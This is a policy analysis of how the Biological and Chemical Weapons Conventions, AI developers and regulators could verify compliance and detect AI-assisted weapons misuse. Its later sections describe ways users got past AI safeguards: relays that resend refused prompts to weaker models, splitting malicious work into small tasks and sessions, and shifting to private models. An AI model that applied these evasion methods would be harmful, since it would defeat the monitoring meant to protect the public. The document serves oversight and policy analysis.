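Existing staff could continue the cheaper work, such as following research, consulting outside experts and starting the list of vendors. Member states could also lend specialists or pay for a single project, as the European Union and the United States did for the working group. These contributions could be enough for a pilot of the declarations system or a historical test of the schedule search. They would be a poor way to pay for permanent AI staff, who need a salary after the project ends, and they would let a few rich donors decide which recommendations go ahead.

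## Can the Biological Weapons Convention respond without inspectors?

The OPCW has inspectors but may have to stop operating in January for lack of money. The BWC has never had any, so its members must deal with AI through reports, consultations and expert advice. Since 2023 they have been negotiating a scientific body that would advise them on new technology, under a mandate that ends this month. The United States went much further in September 2025, promising an AI system that would verify compliance with the treaty.

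### Why the treaty has no inspectors

When governments negotiated the BWC around 1970, the Soviet Union refused on-site inspections. The United States had already renounced biological weapons and thought they had little military use, so it accepted a ban without verification. Soon after signing, the Soviet Union greatly expanded a secret weapons programme, which President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged in 1992. Other members had suspected it for years, but the treaty gave them no right to inspect Soviet laboratories.

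Members tried to close this gap in the 1990s. Government experts examined 21 possible verification measures, and in 1994 a special conference created the Ad Hoc Group to negotiate a legally binding protocol. By spring 2001 its chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, had produced a compromise text of about 200 pages. It would have required states to declare biodefence programmes, high-containment laboratories and certain other sites. A new organisation would have visited some of those sites and investigated suspected breaches.

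The United States rejected the draft protocol in July 2001 and said that more drafting could not fix it. The Bush administration argued that the protocol would not catch cheaters, because a small, ordinary-looking laboratory can do weapons work. It also feared that visits would expose biodefence secrets and confidential business information, a worry that American drug companies shared.

Supporters, including most European governments, accepted that visits would miss some hidden laboratories, but argued that declarations and visits would still make cheating riskier and finally give members a way to investigate a suspicion. CWC inspectors were already working in commercial chemical plants under rules that protect trade secrets. Iran and several other developing countries made a separate complaint that the text did too little to stop rich countries from restricting exports of biological equipment.

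The talks ended without a vote because the group worked by consensus. Its mandate still formally exists, and member states have deliberately left it in place in every later decision on verification.

The American objection about small laboratories has become stronger since 2001, because equipment is cheaper and scientists do more of their design work on computers. Visitors to a declared site would have been unlikely to find a dangerous design on someone's laptop, but they might have noticed the laboratory work needed to turn it into a weapon.

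### Reports, consultations and complaints

Members instead exchange confidence-building measures, which are annual reports on topics such as high-containment laboratories, biodefence research, unusual disease outbreaks, national laws and vaccine production. None of the forms includes questions about AI models. Smith, Brockmann and Bromley (2026) give reporting rates as of mid-2025 in *Preventing Biological Weapons Proliferation*, a paper from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). Of the 189 states that were then members, 60 had reported every year since 2020 and 76 had reported in some years. Thirty-five had submitted no reports since the system began in 1987.

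Smith and colleagues attribute most of the missing reports to staff shortages and poor record-keeping, not political resistance. A missing report is therefore weak evidence that a country is hiding something. Because nobody has the authority to check the reports, submitting a complete one is also weak evidence of compliance.

In 2022 Russia accused the United States and Ukraine of running military biological programmes in Ukrainian laboratories, and used both of the treaty's procedures for suspected breaches, consultation and a complaint to the Security Council. The consultative meeting in September reached no agreed conclusion. Russia then asked the Security Council to set up an investigation, but only China voted with it. The United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained. The proposal would have failed even with more support, because any permanent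 member can veto an investigation, including one into its own conduct.

The UN Secretary-General can investigate the suspected use of a weapon without facing that veto. Under a mechanism that the General Assembly set up in 1987 and the Security Council endorsed in 1988, any UN member can report an alleged chemical, biological or toxin attack, and the Secretary-General can send experts. Governments nominate the experts and laboratories in advance. In 2013 such a team confirmed that someone had used sarin, a nerve agent, near Damascus, though its mandate did not allow it to say who.

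No Secretary-General has yet used the mechanism to investigate an alleged attack with a microbe. Investigators would need the country's consent to enter, and would have to tell a deliberate release from a natural outbreak, perhaps weeks after the first infections. They could examine a pathogen for signs of engineering, whether or not its maker had used AI. But the mechanism covers only alleged use, so a government that learns of a weapon still under development cannot invoke it.

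### The Working Group and its science body

In 2022 the Ninth Review Conference set up a Working Group, open to every member, to strengthen the treaty. It covers seven subjects, including verification, national laws and scientific developments, and decides by consensus. The conference also called for two new mechanisms, one to review science and technology and one to help members with the peaceful uses of biology. According to the analyst Richard Guthrie, who reports on BWC meetings as CBW Events, the conference reached agreement partly by leaving out how either mechanism would work. The Working Group has since spent much of its time on those details.

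The most complete public description of the science mechanism is in the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), which the group's chair circulated in October 2025, though members have since revised parts of it. Under the draft, each member state could nominate one expert to a Review Group, which would meet for four days a year and write a broad survey of its topics. A Reporting Committee of up to 25 scientists would then meet twice, for three days each time, to turn the survey into findings and recommendations. Temporary working groups of up to 15 people could study narrower questions with help from outside specialists. All of these bodies would be advisory, with no power to decide policy.

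The Reporting Committee resembles the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board, which also has 25 members serving in a personal capacity. The OPCW's Director-General appoints that board, but the BWC has no such official, so the Review Conference would have to agree on all 25 names. In February 2026, delegates asked what would happen if it could not agree, according to CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026).

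Governments would also have to agree on the topics. In the October draft, the Review Conference chooses broad themes by consensus, and the annual Meeting of States Parties may assign specific topics within them. Member states and the scientists can propose topics. Some delegations wanted to delete "by consensus" because they thought the Working Group should not tell a Review Conference how to decide. Under the consensus rule, one state could block AI as a theme in 2027, and the scientists might then have to study it under another heading, such as protein design, or wait five years for the next conference.

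Delegations also disagreed about the experts' reports. Some wanted these to require consensus too, although many of them accepted that a report could set out opposing views, according to CBW Events. The October draft requires consensus on a text that includes minority opinions. Speakers at an August 2026 event held by the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR, 2026) said that openly recorded dissent is often more useful to governments than a text on which everyone agrees. This seems right for AI and biology, because specialists disagree about how much a model helps and compromise wording would hide that disagreement.

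On the October timetable, if the 2027 conference approved the mechanism and chose AI as a theme, the first full report would arrive about a year later. A temporary group could start sooner, but it would need money, and under the draft's "silence procedure" any member could block it by objecting before a deadline. This pace is too slow for judging individual models, which developers replace every few months, but adequate for questions that change less quickly, such as which laboratory steps automation has made easier or what a national law on design tools should cover.

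### Whether outside bodies may attend

The mechanism's meetings would be closed, but the draft rules that delegates discussed in February 2026 allow observers. An outside expert would need written permission from the mechanism's chair. A state without an expert at a Review Group meeting could send an observer. All observers would have to be citizens of BWC member states.

Australia pointed out that some observers would represent organisations such as the World Health Organization (WHO). Under the citizenship rule, an Egyptian or Israeli scientist on WHO's staff could not attend, because neither country is a party to the treaty. Delegates questioned whether BWC rules should restrict whom another organisation sends, and had not settled the question when the February reports appeared.

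The BWC's political meetings are more open. Thirty non-governmental organisations and research institutes attended the BWC Meeting of States Parties (2025), and six international bodies applied for observer status, including WHO and the International Atomic Energy Agency but not the OPCW. Specialists in AI testing have also begun to take part informally. In February 2026 a member of the EU AI Office's safety unit spoke at an online briefing for BWC members, which is listed in UNIDIR's *Navigating frontier artificial intelligence* (2026). A government could bring such a specialist into the new mechanism by nominating them as its expert.

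### A rehearsal in Trieste

The InterAcademy Partnership, a network of some 150 academies of science, engineering and medicine, has already tested this design with AI as the topic. It simulated the open stage in an online meeting in November 2023 and the smaller committee in Trieste, Italy, on 27 and 28 February 2024. The organisers invited 38 participants from 32 countries to Trieste, along with 20 online observers, according to the Partnership's *Science and Technology Advisory Mechanism for the Biological Weapons Convention*. One of the vice-chairs came from the US National Academies and one of the rapporteurs from the Pasteur Institute of Iran.

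After three briefings, the participants discussed in two groups how AI could help or harm international cooperation and security. They considered AI-assisted protein design immediately relevant to the treaty because someone could use it to design toxins or prions (infectious proteins). They cautioned that a digital design is not yet a weapon, and they knew of no reported attempt to develop a biological weapon with AI.

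Their practical suggestions were modest. They thought a primer would help BWC members understand what AI tools can do with biological data and what it takes to turn a digital design into a physical product. They also favoured making AI a standing item on a future advisory body's agenda and setting up a temporary group of virologists, microbiologists, biochemists and AI specialists to study protein design and the alteration of known pathogens.

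The participants' report includes their disagreements. One passage says that AI could narrow the gap between rich and poor countries by spreading information, and another says that it could widen the gap because the tools need money and expertise. A note explains that the hopeful discussion had left out the cost of running the tools, which helps a diplomat see which assumption produced which conclusion.

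The exercise also showed how quickly such advice can become outdated. In 2024 the participants listed protein-design tools' inability to scale up to more complex systems, such as viruses, as a limitation. In August 2026 the Working Group's chair, the Brazilian ambassador Frederico Meyer, opened a session by pointing to recent reports of AI designing viruses not previously seen in nature, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). A body that reported only every five years would not have updated the 2024 assessment by then.

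Trieste is weaker evidence that the real mechanism could agree on advice. The organisers chose the participants, who spoke without attribution and did not try to write recommendations. In the real Review Group, governments would nominate the experts and read the results with their own interests in mind. The group could probably agree on a description of what protein-design software can do, but a recommendation that states restrict access to it would be much harder to agree on, because many members see such restrictions as a way of keeping technology from them.

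### The December deadline

The 2022 conference urged the Working Group to finish before the end of 2025. When the group missed that target, delegates had agreed on about half of the draft, according to CBW Events. The share rose to roughly 70% in February 2026 and 90.6% by 18 August. At the end of August, the Implementation Support Unit calculated that 93.5% of the draft had been agreed, either formally or in informal talks.

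These percentages overstate how close the members are. All agreement is provisional until they accept the whole report, so a state that objects to one paragraph can still withdraw its support for the others. On the opening day in August, some delegations refused to confirm in the formal meeting what they had accepted informally. Meyer sent them home early and told them to think about whether they wanted "to be serious and go on with the work".

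The hardest dispute is over refusals to export biological equipment. Some importing countries want to be able to challenge these refusals, while exporters insist on deciding for themselves whether a sale could contribute to a weapon. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* describes the question as still deeply contested after the August session. The dispute could also delay the science mechanism, because many members will accept that mechanism only together with the one on peaceful cooperation. Delegates have reordered paragraphs so that the two decisions mirror each other.

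Guthrie identifies Iran and Russia as the delegations that had raised objections in recent sessions. A week before the August meeting, their ministers agreed to cooperate more closely in international forums and mentioned the BWC by name. The United States also refused to agree on several points. It wanted only member states to be allowed to pay into the fund for peaceful cooperation, which would exclude the European Union, and it alone blocked a compromise on regional and gender balance in the selection of scientific experts.

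Delegates made progress on the science mechanism in August. They agreed that the Review Group would report to members every year and give each Review Conference a compilation of its reports. They also settled the text on its topics and on how to replace members of the Reporting Committee. Meyer had set aside two wider questions, the role of consensus and the powers of the annual Meeting of States Parties, because views on them differed so widely.

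The tenth and last session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026. The UN's *Session Program* (2026) places it in the temporary Tempus building in Geneva. Guthrie found that small-group talks had worked better in August, when delegates had several small rooms one floor below the main hall. The annual Meeting of States Parties follows from 14 to 16 December and will choose the dates of the 2027 Review Conference. That conference must approve the Working Group's recommendations before they take effect. Meyer wants it to be able to carry them out at once, because any decision it only prepared might have to wait until the next conference in 2032.

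On the last day of the August session, Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who had presided over the 2022 conference, said he was optimistic but warned that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding". Guthrie writes in CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) that after a failure many states would not want to pay for another four years of talks. A few delegates have privately wondered whether to move some of the work to the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of biological weapons. Science advice about investigating alleged attacks could fit there, but advice about AI as an aid to developing weapons would fit less well because the protocol does not ban development.

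Even a successful session would not give the convention inspectors. The October 2025 draft proposes a further working group on verification, which would consider declarations, on-site and off-site checks, ways to investigate suspicions and perhaps a permanent organisation. The group would normally report to the 2032 conference.

### The American promise of AI verification

President Trump told the UN General Assembly on 23 September 2025 that he would lead an international effort to enforce the BWC by "pioneering an AI verification system that everyone can trust". He did not explain in the speech what data the system would use, who would run it, or what would happen after it flagged a possible violation.

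Few details seem to have followed. In March 2026 Smith and colleagues wrote that AI-enabled verification had not moved beyond exploratory discussion in the BWC, and they named no country that had joined the American effort. Guthrie's reports on the August 2026 session do not mention the system, but they record that the United States questioned references to "legally-binding" verification measures. A government can support AI analysis and still oppose binding inspections, but it would then have to explain how anyone would confirm the software's findings.

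Smith and colleagues describe the data such a system might use, including satellite images, scientific publications, other public information and the members' own confidence-building reports. Software could compare these sources far faster than analysts can. For example, it might detect that a country had published research from a high-containment laboratory that was missing from its reports. But the sources are incomplete. A secret programme would not publish its results, a satellite image of a laboratory reveals little about the work inside, and many states submit no reports.

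Even an accurate monitoring system would also produce mostly false alarms if violations were rare. Suppose a system monitored 10,000 laboratories, ten of which were hiding weapons work. If it caught nine of the ten and wrongly flagged only 1% of the rest, it would produce nine correct alarms and about 100 false ones, so only about one alarm in 12 would be right. These figures are invented, and no known system comes close to such accuracy in biology. Under a treaty with inspectors, the inspectors could check the 109 flagged sites, whereas BWC members could only argue about them.

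A deeper objection is that AI cannot determine intent, and the BWC bans work according to its purpose. A laboratory growing a pathogen for a vaccine may look much like one growing it for a weapon. The scientists in Trieste accepted that AI could help find patterns of secret purchasing or worrying publications, but thought it probably could not determine intent without further questions. Smith and colleagues add that the BWC has no agreed procedure for challenging or acting on an AI-generated finding. An accused state could dismiss a finding from an American system as an accusation by the United States.

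Supporters could fairly reply that human inspectors also have to infer purpose from quantities, equipment, secrecy and false statements, and that software can help find some of this evidence. That is a good reason to use AI to decide which questions to ask, but not to decide who has broken the treaty, because somebody still has to visit the site, interview the staff and hear the government's explanation.

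### Smaller jobs for AI

Smith and colleagues recommend more limited uses. Governments and laboratories would mostly use the software to keep their own records in order, rather than to judge other countries. Many laboratories already log who enters, which samples people remove and how much material they use. A model trained on normal activity could flag an unusual withdrawal of samples, or a use of chemicals that does not match the approved experiment, and a safety officer would then investigate.

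Governments could use language models to prepare their confidence-building reports. The software could collect information from several ministries, compare it with previous years and flag unexplained changes, such as a laboratory disappearing from the list. An official would check the draft before sending it. Smith and colleagues found no case of a state using AI for this, though customs and financial authorities already use it for similar paperwork. States fail to submit reports mainly because they lack staff, so this is probably the most useful thing AI could do for the BWC soon.

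They also suggest distributed ledgers, shared records that participants cannot secretly change. A government could store a "hash" of each report, a short code computed from the file that changes if anyone alters the file. Other states could then confirm that a report was unaltered without seeing confidential attachments, but they could not tell whether it was true when the government wrote it. Low participation could also be a problem. IBM and the shipping company Maersk closed a ledger for world trade after too few businesses joined.

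These tools depend on honest users. A laboratory's monitoring system could expose a rogue employee, but a government with a secret weapons programme would control the system and its records. Poorer states may also lack the digital records that the software needs, so better reporting could make rich countries look more trustworthy than they are.

The VERIBIO project at two Hamburg universities, which UNIDIR heard from at the August event, comes closer to verification. Its researchers are training an AI model to recognise the normal "fingerprint" of bacteria in an industrial process. A change could mean that someone had replaced the bacteria with a strain that makes a harmful agent. The researchers want to detect this without revealing the company's methods, which would answer one of the American objections of 2001. The work is at an early stage, and a company would have to let someone install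 the monitoring equipment.

VERTIC, a London organisation that specialises in verification, and King's College London mapped hypothetical routes from obtaining an agent to making a weapon. They identified what an outsider might observe at each stage and which monitoring measures would detect it, and found important gaps in the current confidence-building reports. Such a study could give the American proposal the detail it lacks by showing which signs an AI system should look for and where members would still need to send a person.

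## Who could notice misuse as it happens?

When someone uses AI to work towards a chemical or biological weapon, the first signs usually appear in the records of private companies, such as a chatbot's message history, a molecule submitted to a design tool or an order for DNA. Each company sees only some of these signs and seldom knows why a customer wants something. Very little of what the companies notice reaches an AI safety institute or a treaty body. The BWC has no inspectors, and if it did, they would look for weapons work in laboratories and government records.

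### Testing, misuse monitoring and verification

People use "monitoring AI" to mean three activities. Testing, which institutes and developers do mostly before release, shows what a model could help someone do. Misuse monitoring means watching for people or groups who try to use AI for a banned purpose, which is a job for companies and the police. Verification means checking whether a state keeps its treaty obligations, as OPCW inspectors do at chemical plants.

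Testing a model, monitoring its users and accusing a state of breaking a treaty require different evidence. Testers write their own questions, so they don't need to read anyone's private messages. A developer that monitors its customers has to examine their messages, usually with software, and its terms of service let it close an account on suspicion. A government that accuses another of breaking a treaty needs evidence that third countries will accept and that the accused government can answer.

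A finding from model tests, usage logs or inspections proves little about what the other two would find. If a test shows that a model gives good advice on growing a virus, it doesn't follow that any user has asked for that advice. A log may show that someone did ask, but not that the person works for a government. Inspectors may also find a country's declarations in order while a private citizen there is trying to make a poison.

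Misuse monitoring and verification overlap when the suspicious user works for a state. A company might then hold evidence relevant to a treaty, but it has no standing to use that evidence. A BWC member could raise the matter under Article V, but only if it obtained the evidence and was willing to present it.

### Who sees which signal

Developers of general-purpose models have the widest view. They can examine messages, payment details and IP addresses, and can follow a project for weeks if the user keeps to one account. They can seldom tell what happens offline, including whether the user ever bought a chemical or entered a laboratory.

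Vendors of chemical and biological design tools receive molecules or protein sequences, which are more precise than questions in prose. Software can compare these submissions with a list of known dangers. But the vendor may not know who submitted them, and publishers of free tools receive no record of how people use their copies.

AI agents divide the evidence of misuse further. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) warns that a general model and a biological tool may together have abilities that tests of either one alone would miss. Monitoring has a similar weakness, because the model's developer may see an agent's plan while the tool's vendor sees one sequence out of hundreds, and neither would necessarily recognise the project.

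Remote ("cloud") laboratories may be the best place to look for misuse. The provider knows what the customer asked for, which ingredients the robots used and what they produced, even if the customer lives in another country and never buys a controlled chemical. The OPCW's working group therefore thinks that checking platform logins, job submissions and activity logs may become a useful addition to monitoring purchases.

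Self-driving laboratories leave a less clear record of what the customer intended. A customer might enter only a broad goal, and the system might arrive at a toxic compound that nobody requested. The log would record what the machines did but not whether the customer wanted it. How much a provider could notice also depends on what it chooses to record. The working group suggests that the OPCW encourage providers to check their customers, learn which materials governments control and set up a procedure for suspicious requests.

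Suppliers of DNA and chemicals see orders, delivery addresses and sometimes the customer's stated purpose. DNA suppliers can also screen the ordered sequence. An order is closer to a physical weapon than a chat log is, but suppliers don't know what the customer asked an AI model beforehand, and a careful buyer can split an order among several sellers.

Police and intelligence services are best placed to learn someone's motive. They can use informants, intercept communications and, with legal authority, obtain and compare records from several companies. They cannot do this for everyone who asks about toxins, so they need a tip or another reason to start investigating.

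Safety institutes and treaty bodies directly see almost no misuse of AI as it happens. Institutes test models but don't monitor the models' later conversations with the public. The OPCW receives declarations from states, and the BWC's Implementation Support Unit receives annual reports. Anthropic wrote in September 2026 that AI providers have "threat-relevant visibility into real-world use that even governments and intergovernmental organizations lack", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*.

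### The OPCW's four indicators

The OPCW's working group proposed a list of warning signs and suggested four kinds to start it. It drew them from published reviews and guidance, including the second draft of NIST AI 800-1, the unfinished American guide to misuse risk. The group did not estimate how often innocent people would trigger these signs, though they would probably trigger most of them very often.

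The first indicator is the acquisition or synthesis of scheduled or toxic chemicals, or new variants of them, "without legitimate context". Industry uses toxic chemicals routinely, and pesticide researchers, toxicologists and makers of gas detectors study them. The indicator is much more selective if it covers only Schedule 1, because few laboratories are allowed to hold those chemicals. Even then, a software vendor that looked only at queries would flag students and journalists reading about a poisoning. The lack of legitimate context is the useful part of this indicator, but a vendor usually cannot judge it without knowing who the customer is.

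The second is unusual query patterns on synthesis platforms, which the group's findings describe as repeated or escalating high-risk requests. A medicinal chemist may legitimately submit hundreds of variants of one molecule in an afternoon, and an AI agent working for that chemist may submit thousands. A vendor could reduce false alarms by comparing each customer with similar customers, so that heavy use raised an alarm for a new private account but not for a pharmaceutical company. However, this would also make misuse at an established laboratory harder to notice.

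The group's third sign is anonymous access for sensitive queries, especially through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program use another. Many companies have a legitimate reason to want anonymity, since a list of molecules can reveal a drug programme before the patent application. Some scientists also use relays because a developer does not serve their country. Anthropic's terms exclude China, Iran and Russia, among other countries, so scientists there must conceal something to use its models, whatever their research is for. Anonymity is weak evidence by itself but matters more alongside other signs.

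The last warning sign, rapid prototyping of new precursors or intermediates (the compounds made on the way to a final product), is perhaps the least selective. Drug discovery consists largely of this work, and self-driving laboratories exist to speed it up. In its findings, the group adds the condition that the compounds lack a clear commercial or research justification, but a company may not want to explain its reasons to a vendor.

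The signs would be more useful in combination. For example, an anonymous new customer might ask about a scheduled chemical and then try to have a remote laboratory make a close relative of it. Each act might have an innocent explanation, but the combination deserves attention. No single company is likely to see the whole sequence.

The working group wants the OPCW to keep updating the list and to consider workshops where national experts would develop it. Hotchkiss and Mousannif present it as a form of early warning. The experts should test the indicators on records of ordinary chemical work before recommending them, since indicators that also fit much legitimate pharmaceutical work would waste a National Authority's time. They would also have to decide what to publish, because general categories help an attacker little but exact thresholds would show how to stay below them.

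The group also counts accidents as misuse. A chemist might make something dangerous by relying on bad software advice, and a vendor who saw the same indicators could call to warn them. A mistaken call would do little harm compared with a mistaken police visit.

### Why most alarms would be false

False alarms would be an even bigger problem for a chatbot developer than for an AI system that checked laboratories for BWC violations, because malicious users are probably a much smaller share of users than violators are of laboratories. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users, 100 of whom want to make a weapon. A filter that catches 90% of those 100 and wrongly flags 0.01% of the rest would produce 90 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones, so fewer than 1% of the people it flagged would be malicious.

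The odds that a flagged user is malicious equal the odds before the flag multiplied by the ratio of the filter's detection rate to its false-alarm rate. Here the starting odds are about one in a million, and the ratio is 0.9 divided by 0.0001, or 9,000. The resulting odds are about 0.009 to 1, or nine malicious users for every 1,000 innocent ones among those flagged. A flagged user is still very unlikely to be malicious because so few users are malicious to begin with.

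Suppose the company then applies a second, independent check to everyone it flagged. This check also catches 90% of the malicious users and wrongly confirms 1% of the innocent ones. About 81 malicious users and 100 innocent ones remain under suspicion, so around 45% of that group is malicious. The two checks together have missed 19 of the 100 malicious users.

| Stage | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
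|---|---:|---:|---:|
| First filter | 90 | about 10,000 | about 0.9% |
| After the second check | about 81 | about 100 | about 45% |

All these figures are invented, and the second check works so well only because it is independent of the first. The OPCW's report explains the same principle for chemical detectors: if two sensors measure different properties, a harmless substance that sets off the first is unlikely to set off the second. A second program that reads the same messages is a poor substitute for an independent check, because both programs may flag a vaccine researcher's questions for the same reason. If the second program also flagged 30% of the innocent users whom the first filter flagged, 3,000 false alarms would remain alongside the 81 true ones.

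A better second check would use a different kind of evidence, such as whether the user works at a real laboratory, whether that laboratory has approved the project and whether the user has ordered relevant materials. Gathering this evidence takes time and usually requires help from outside the company. Confirming that someone is a scientist also may not reveal what they intend.

False alarms would fall unevenly on the public. If one million of the users were biologists and chemists, and they accounted for nearly all the false alarms, about 1% of these scientists would be under suspicion at any time. Some would stop using the service, and others would learn to word their questions to avoid triggering the filter, which would make attackers' evasive wording harder to notice.

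### Sending alerts abroad

A company that sent every first-stage alarm to the authorities would report more than 100 innocent people for each malicious one. If the alarms were spread evenly over the CWC's 193 members, each country would receive about 52, and more than half the countries would have no real case. A National Authority with a few staff could not investigate 52 scientists properly. It might ignore all the alarms or question people whose work is lawful.

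After the second check there would be about one alert per country, which is manageable, but more than half the people named would still be innocent. In a country with weak courts, an accusation of weapons work could put a scientist in prison. It is therefore reasonable to keep personal details within one country until someone has checked them against independent evidence, except when an attack seems imminent.

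Companies can exchange other information with less risk to individuals. A description of how users evaded a filter need not name anyone, and it would help another developer find the same behaviour in its own records. The description still needs protection, because another attacker could copy the method.

The obvious recipient of a confirmed alert is the government of the country where the user lives, since its police can act. If the user works for that government, however, the alert tells a possible violator that someone is watching. The sender must then choose another government, which may have its own reasons for accusing a rival. (Whether the institutes and treaty bodies could provide a better channel for passing warnings on is a question for a later section.)

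### What Anthropic found

Developers have published threat reports for several years, mostly about cyberattacks, fraud and propaganda. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), which describes activity between December 2025 and August 2026, also covers biology. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* calls it the industry's first known admission that AI misuse and biological weapons development overlap, a stronger claim than Anthropic makes.

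Anthropic presented five biological cases, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research*. One involved chikungunya (a mosquito-borne virus), one bird flu, one orthopoxviruses (the group that includes smallpox), and two toxins. None seems to have involved a conventional chemical agent, although toxins fall under both the Chemical Weapons Convention and the Biological Weapons Convention.

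In the chikungunya case, someone asked for help with a grant application for work that could have made the virus spread more easily and evade the immune system. A filter blocked the request in May 2026. Anthropic then linked the project to a military research institute, although the application described the researchers as civilians. The request had come through another company's platform, which disguised its users' locations and, when Claude refused a prompt, sent it to models with weaker safeguards. Anthropic banned the accounts and worked with partners to take down the relays, but the operator returned with new identities.

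The bird flu researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. Filters blocked the researcher from using Anthropic's more capable models, and the company judged that the weaker ones gave only limited help, mostly with study design and data analysis. The work was dual-use, since understanding how a virus adapts to mammals can help scientists recognise a dangerous strain in nature or create one.

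Anthropic looked over 30 days of activity and found about 35 research efforts that might be concerning, Scripps News reports. That is few enough for people to examine one by one, yet Anthropic still could not determine the users' intent. They were working scientists, and the company said that it could not "assert that they intended harm", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. It did not claim to have caught anyone building a weapon.

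Anthropic acted partly because of who the users seemed to be. It suspected that the researchers in all five cases either had ties to a government or military in a country it does not serve, or had hidden their location and identity, according to the Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says It Blocked State-Linked Scientists From Using Claude For Bioweapons Research*. Concealment was a good reason to close an account because it broke the terms of service, but it is much weaker evidence of a weapons programme, since people in those countries have to hide their location to use the service at all.

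Outsiders cannot check Anthropic's conclusions because it withheld the names of the people, institutions and countries, saying that identifying them could expose them to harm. Withholding the names is fair to scientists who may be innocent, but it also prevents a BWC member from using the published report to ask another government for an explanation. Anthropic says it shared intelligence with authorities and industry partners "where appropriate", but there is no public sign that any of it reached the OPCW or the Implementation Support Unit.

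Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense, responded that companies should allow only trusted researchers to use AI tools capable of this level of biological work (quoted in The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*). Monitors would then have fewer people to watch and better information about each. But the users in these cases seem to have been qualified scientists, so a credential check would not have excluded all of them unless it also considered their country and employer. Such a check would deny many honest researchers access because of their nationality.

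### The exchange between firms

A user banned by one developer can go to another. In March 2025, members of the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body that helped fund the Active Site trial, agreed to share safety information. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists the participants as Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

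The agreement covers threats to models, weaknesses such as jailbreaks, and dangerous capabilities, including those that could help with chemical or biological weapons. Recipients may use the information only for specified safety and security purposes, such as improving filters or preparing for incidents. The forum has also set up legal safeguards to protect trade secrets and prevent breaches of competition law, which can make rivals cautious about exchanging information.

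Members have used the agreement to share security weaknesses and collections of jailbreaks, and to develop guidance on ambiguous biological requests, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. The forum has not published enough detail for outsiders to judge how much misuse this has prevented.

The agreement may not cover the kind of user Anthropic described. It defines "threats" as attempts to gain unauthorised access to models or manipulate them. Someone who uses a jailbreak or a false identity probably qualifies, but a registered scientist who asks a series of harmless-looking questions may not. Anthropic did pass findings from its biological cases to other AI companies, though it is unclear from the accounts whether it used the forum.

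The forum's membership is a larger limitation. No Chinese developer takes part, and neither do most remote laboratories, DNA suppliers or makers of specialised biological or chemical tools. The forum plans to try sharing information with other leading AI companies. In May 2026 it was still exploring how to share with governments, so even the institutes had no regular way to receive information through the exchange.

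### Duties to report incidents

The forum distinguishes this voluntary exchange from incident reporting, in which a company formally notifies an authority after a defined event, usually because the law requires it. Containing the damage is a separate task, called incident response, and an authority that receives a report may have nobody able to act on it.

Under the EU's AI Act, makers of the most powerful general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. Serious incidents include events that lead to death, serious harm to health or major damage to property. Developers that signed the code of practice have agreed to reporting deadlines, such as ten days for an initial report when a model may have contributed to a death.

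California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. Developers must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Under the law, critical incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk, such as a model giving expert-level help with a chemical or biological weapon that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. New York's RAISE Act, which sets a 72-hour deadline, takes effect in January 2027.

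These laws probably would not have required Anthropic to report its five biological cases. They mostly require reports when harm has occurred or a model has escaped control, and a blocked request or banned account is at most a warning of future harm. Authorities in Europe and California would therefore learn of a successful attack through these channels but might never learn of earlier attempts.

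A duty to report every suspicious user would go too far. The Frontier Model Forum argues that broad definitions bury the important reports and that companies will share less voluntarily if sharing triggers legal duties. The forum represents companies that would bear the cost of reporting, so it has an interest in narrow rules, but the likely number of false alarms is also a reason to keep the rules narrow. A more useful duty would cover cases that a company has investigated and still considers serious, even if nobody has come to harm. In its June policy proposals, Anthropic (2026) asked governments to require developers to disclose risks as well as incidents on an ongoing basis.

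Neither the European nor the Californian law names a treaty body as a recipient of incident reports. The AI Office or an American agency could pass information to the diplomats who deal with the OPCW and the BWC, but the laws do not require this. California will publish anonymous annual summaries from 2027. These could show whether such incidents are becoming more common, but they would not identify a case that a treaty member could pursue.

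### What monitoring would miss

The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the binary* points out that a developer cannot monitor an open-weight model that runs on someone else's computer, or recall it after release. The operator of a website that distributes the model may know who downloaded it, but millions of people download such models for ordinary reasons. A company that rents out the computers the model runs on may see heavy use without knowing what the model is doing.

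Users can also move from a monitored model to a private one. Anthropic describes a consultant, probably based in Mali, who used Claude to design a surveillance system for the state's intelligence service. It ran on local models, so closing the consultant's account stopped further design work but did not affect the system. A weapons project could likewise use a commercial model for the difficult planning and a private one for questions that would raise an alarm.

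Splitting a project into small requests is another way to avoid notice. In one of Anthropic's cyber cases, Claude refused nine out of ten plainly malicious requests from an Iranian user, but the safeguards worked less consistently when the user divided the work into smaller tasks and sessions. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* notes that this is harder to detect in biology because each request may look like legitimate research. A developer can piece the project together by linking the sessions, but if the user has spread them across several companies, those companies would have to compare records.

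Comparing records on that scale would seriously intrude on privacy. People tell chatbots about their health, work and families, and a system that linked everyone's conversations across services could help a government find its critics. Shorter storage periods protect users but leave investigators with less evidence of a project carried out slowly. As a compromise, companies could keep most records in-house and let investigators request specific ones after an independent check has confirmed an alarm, preferably with a court's approval.

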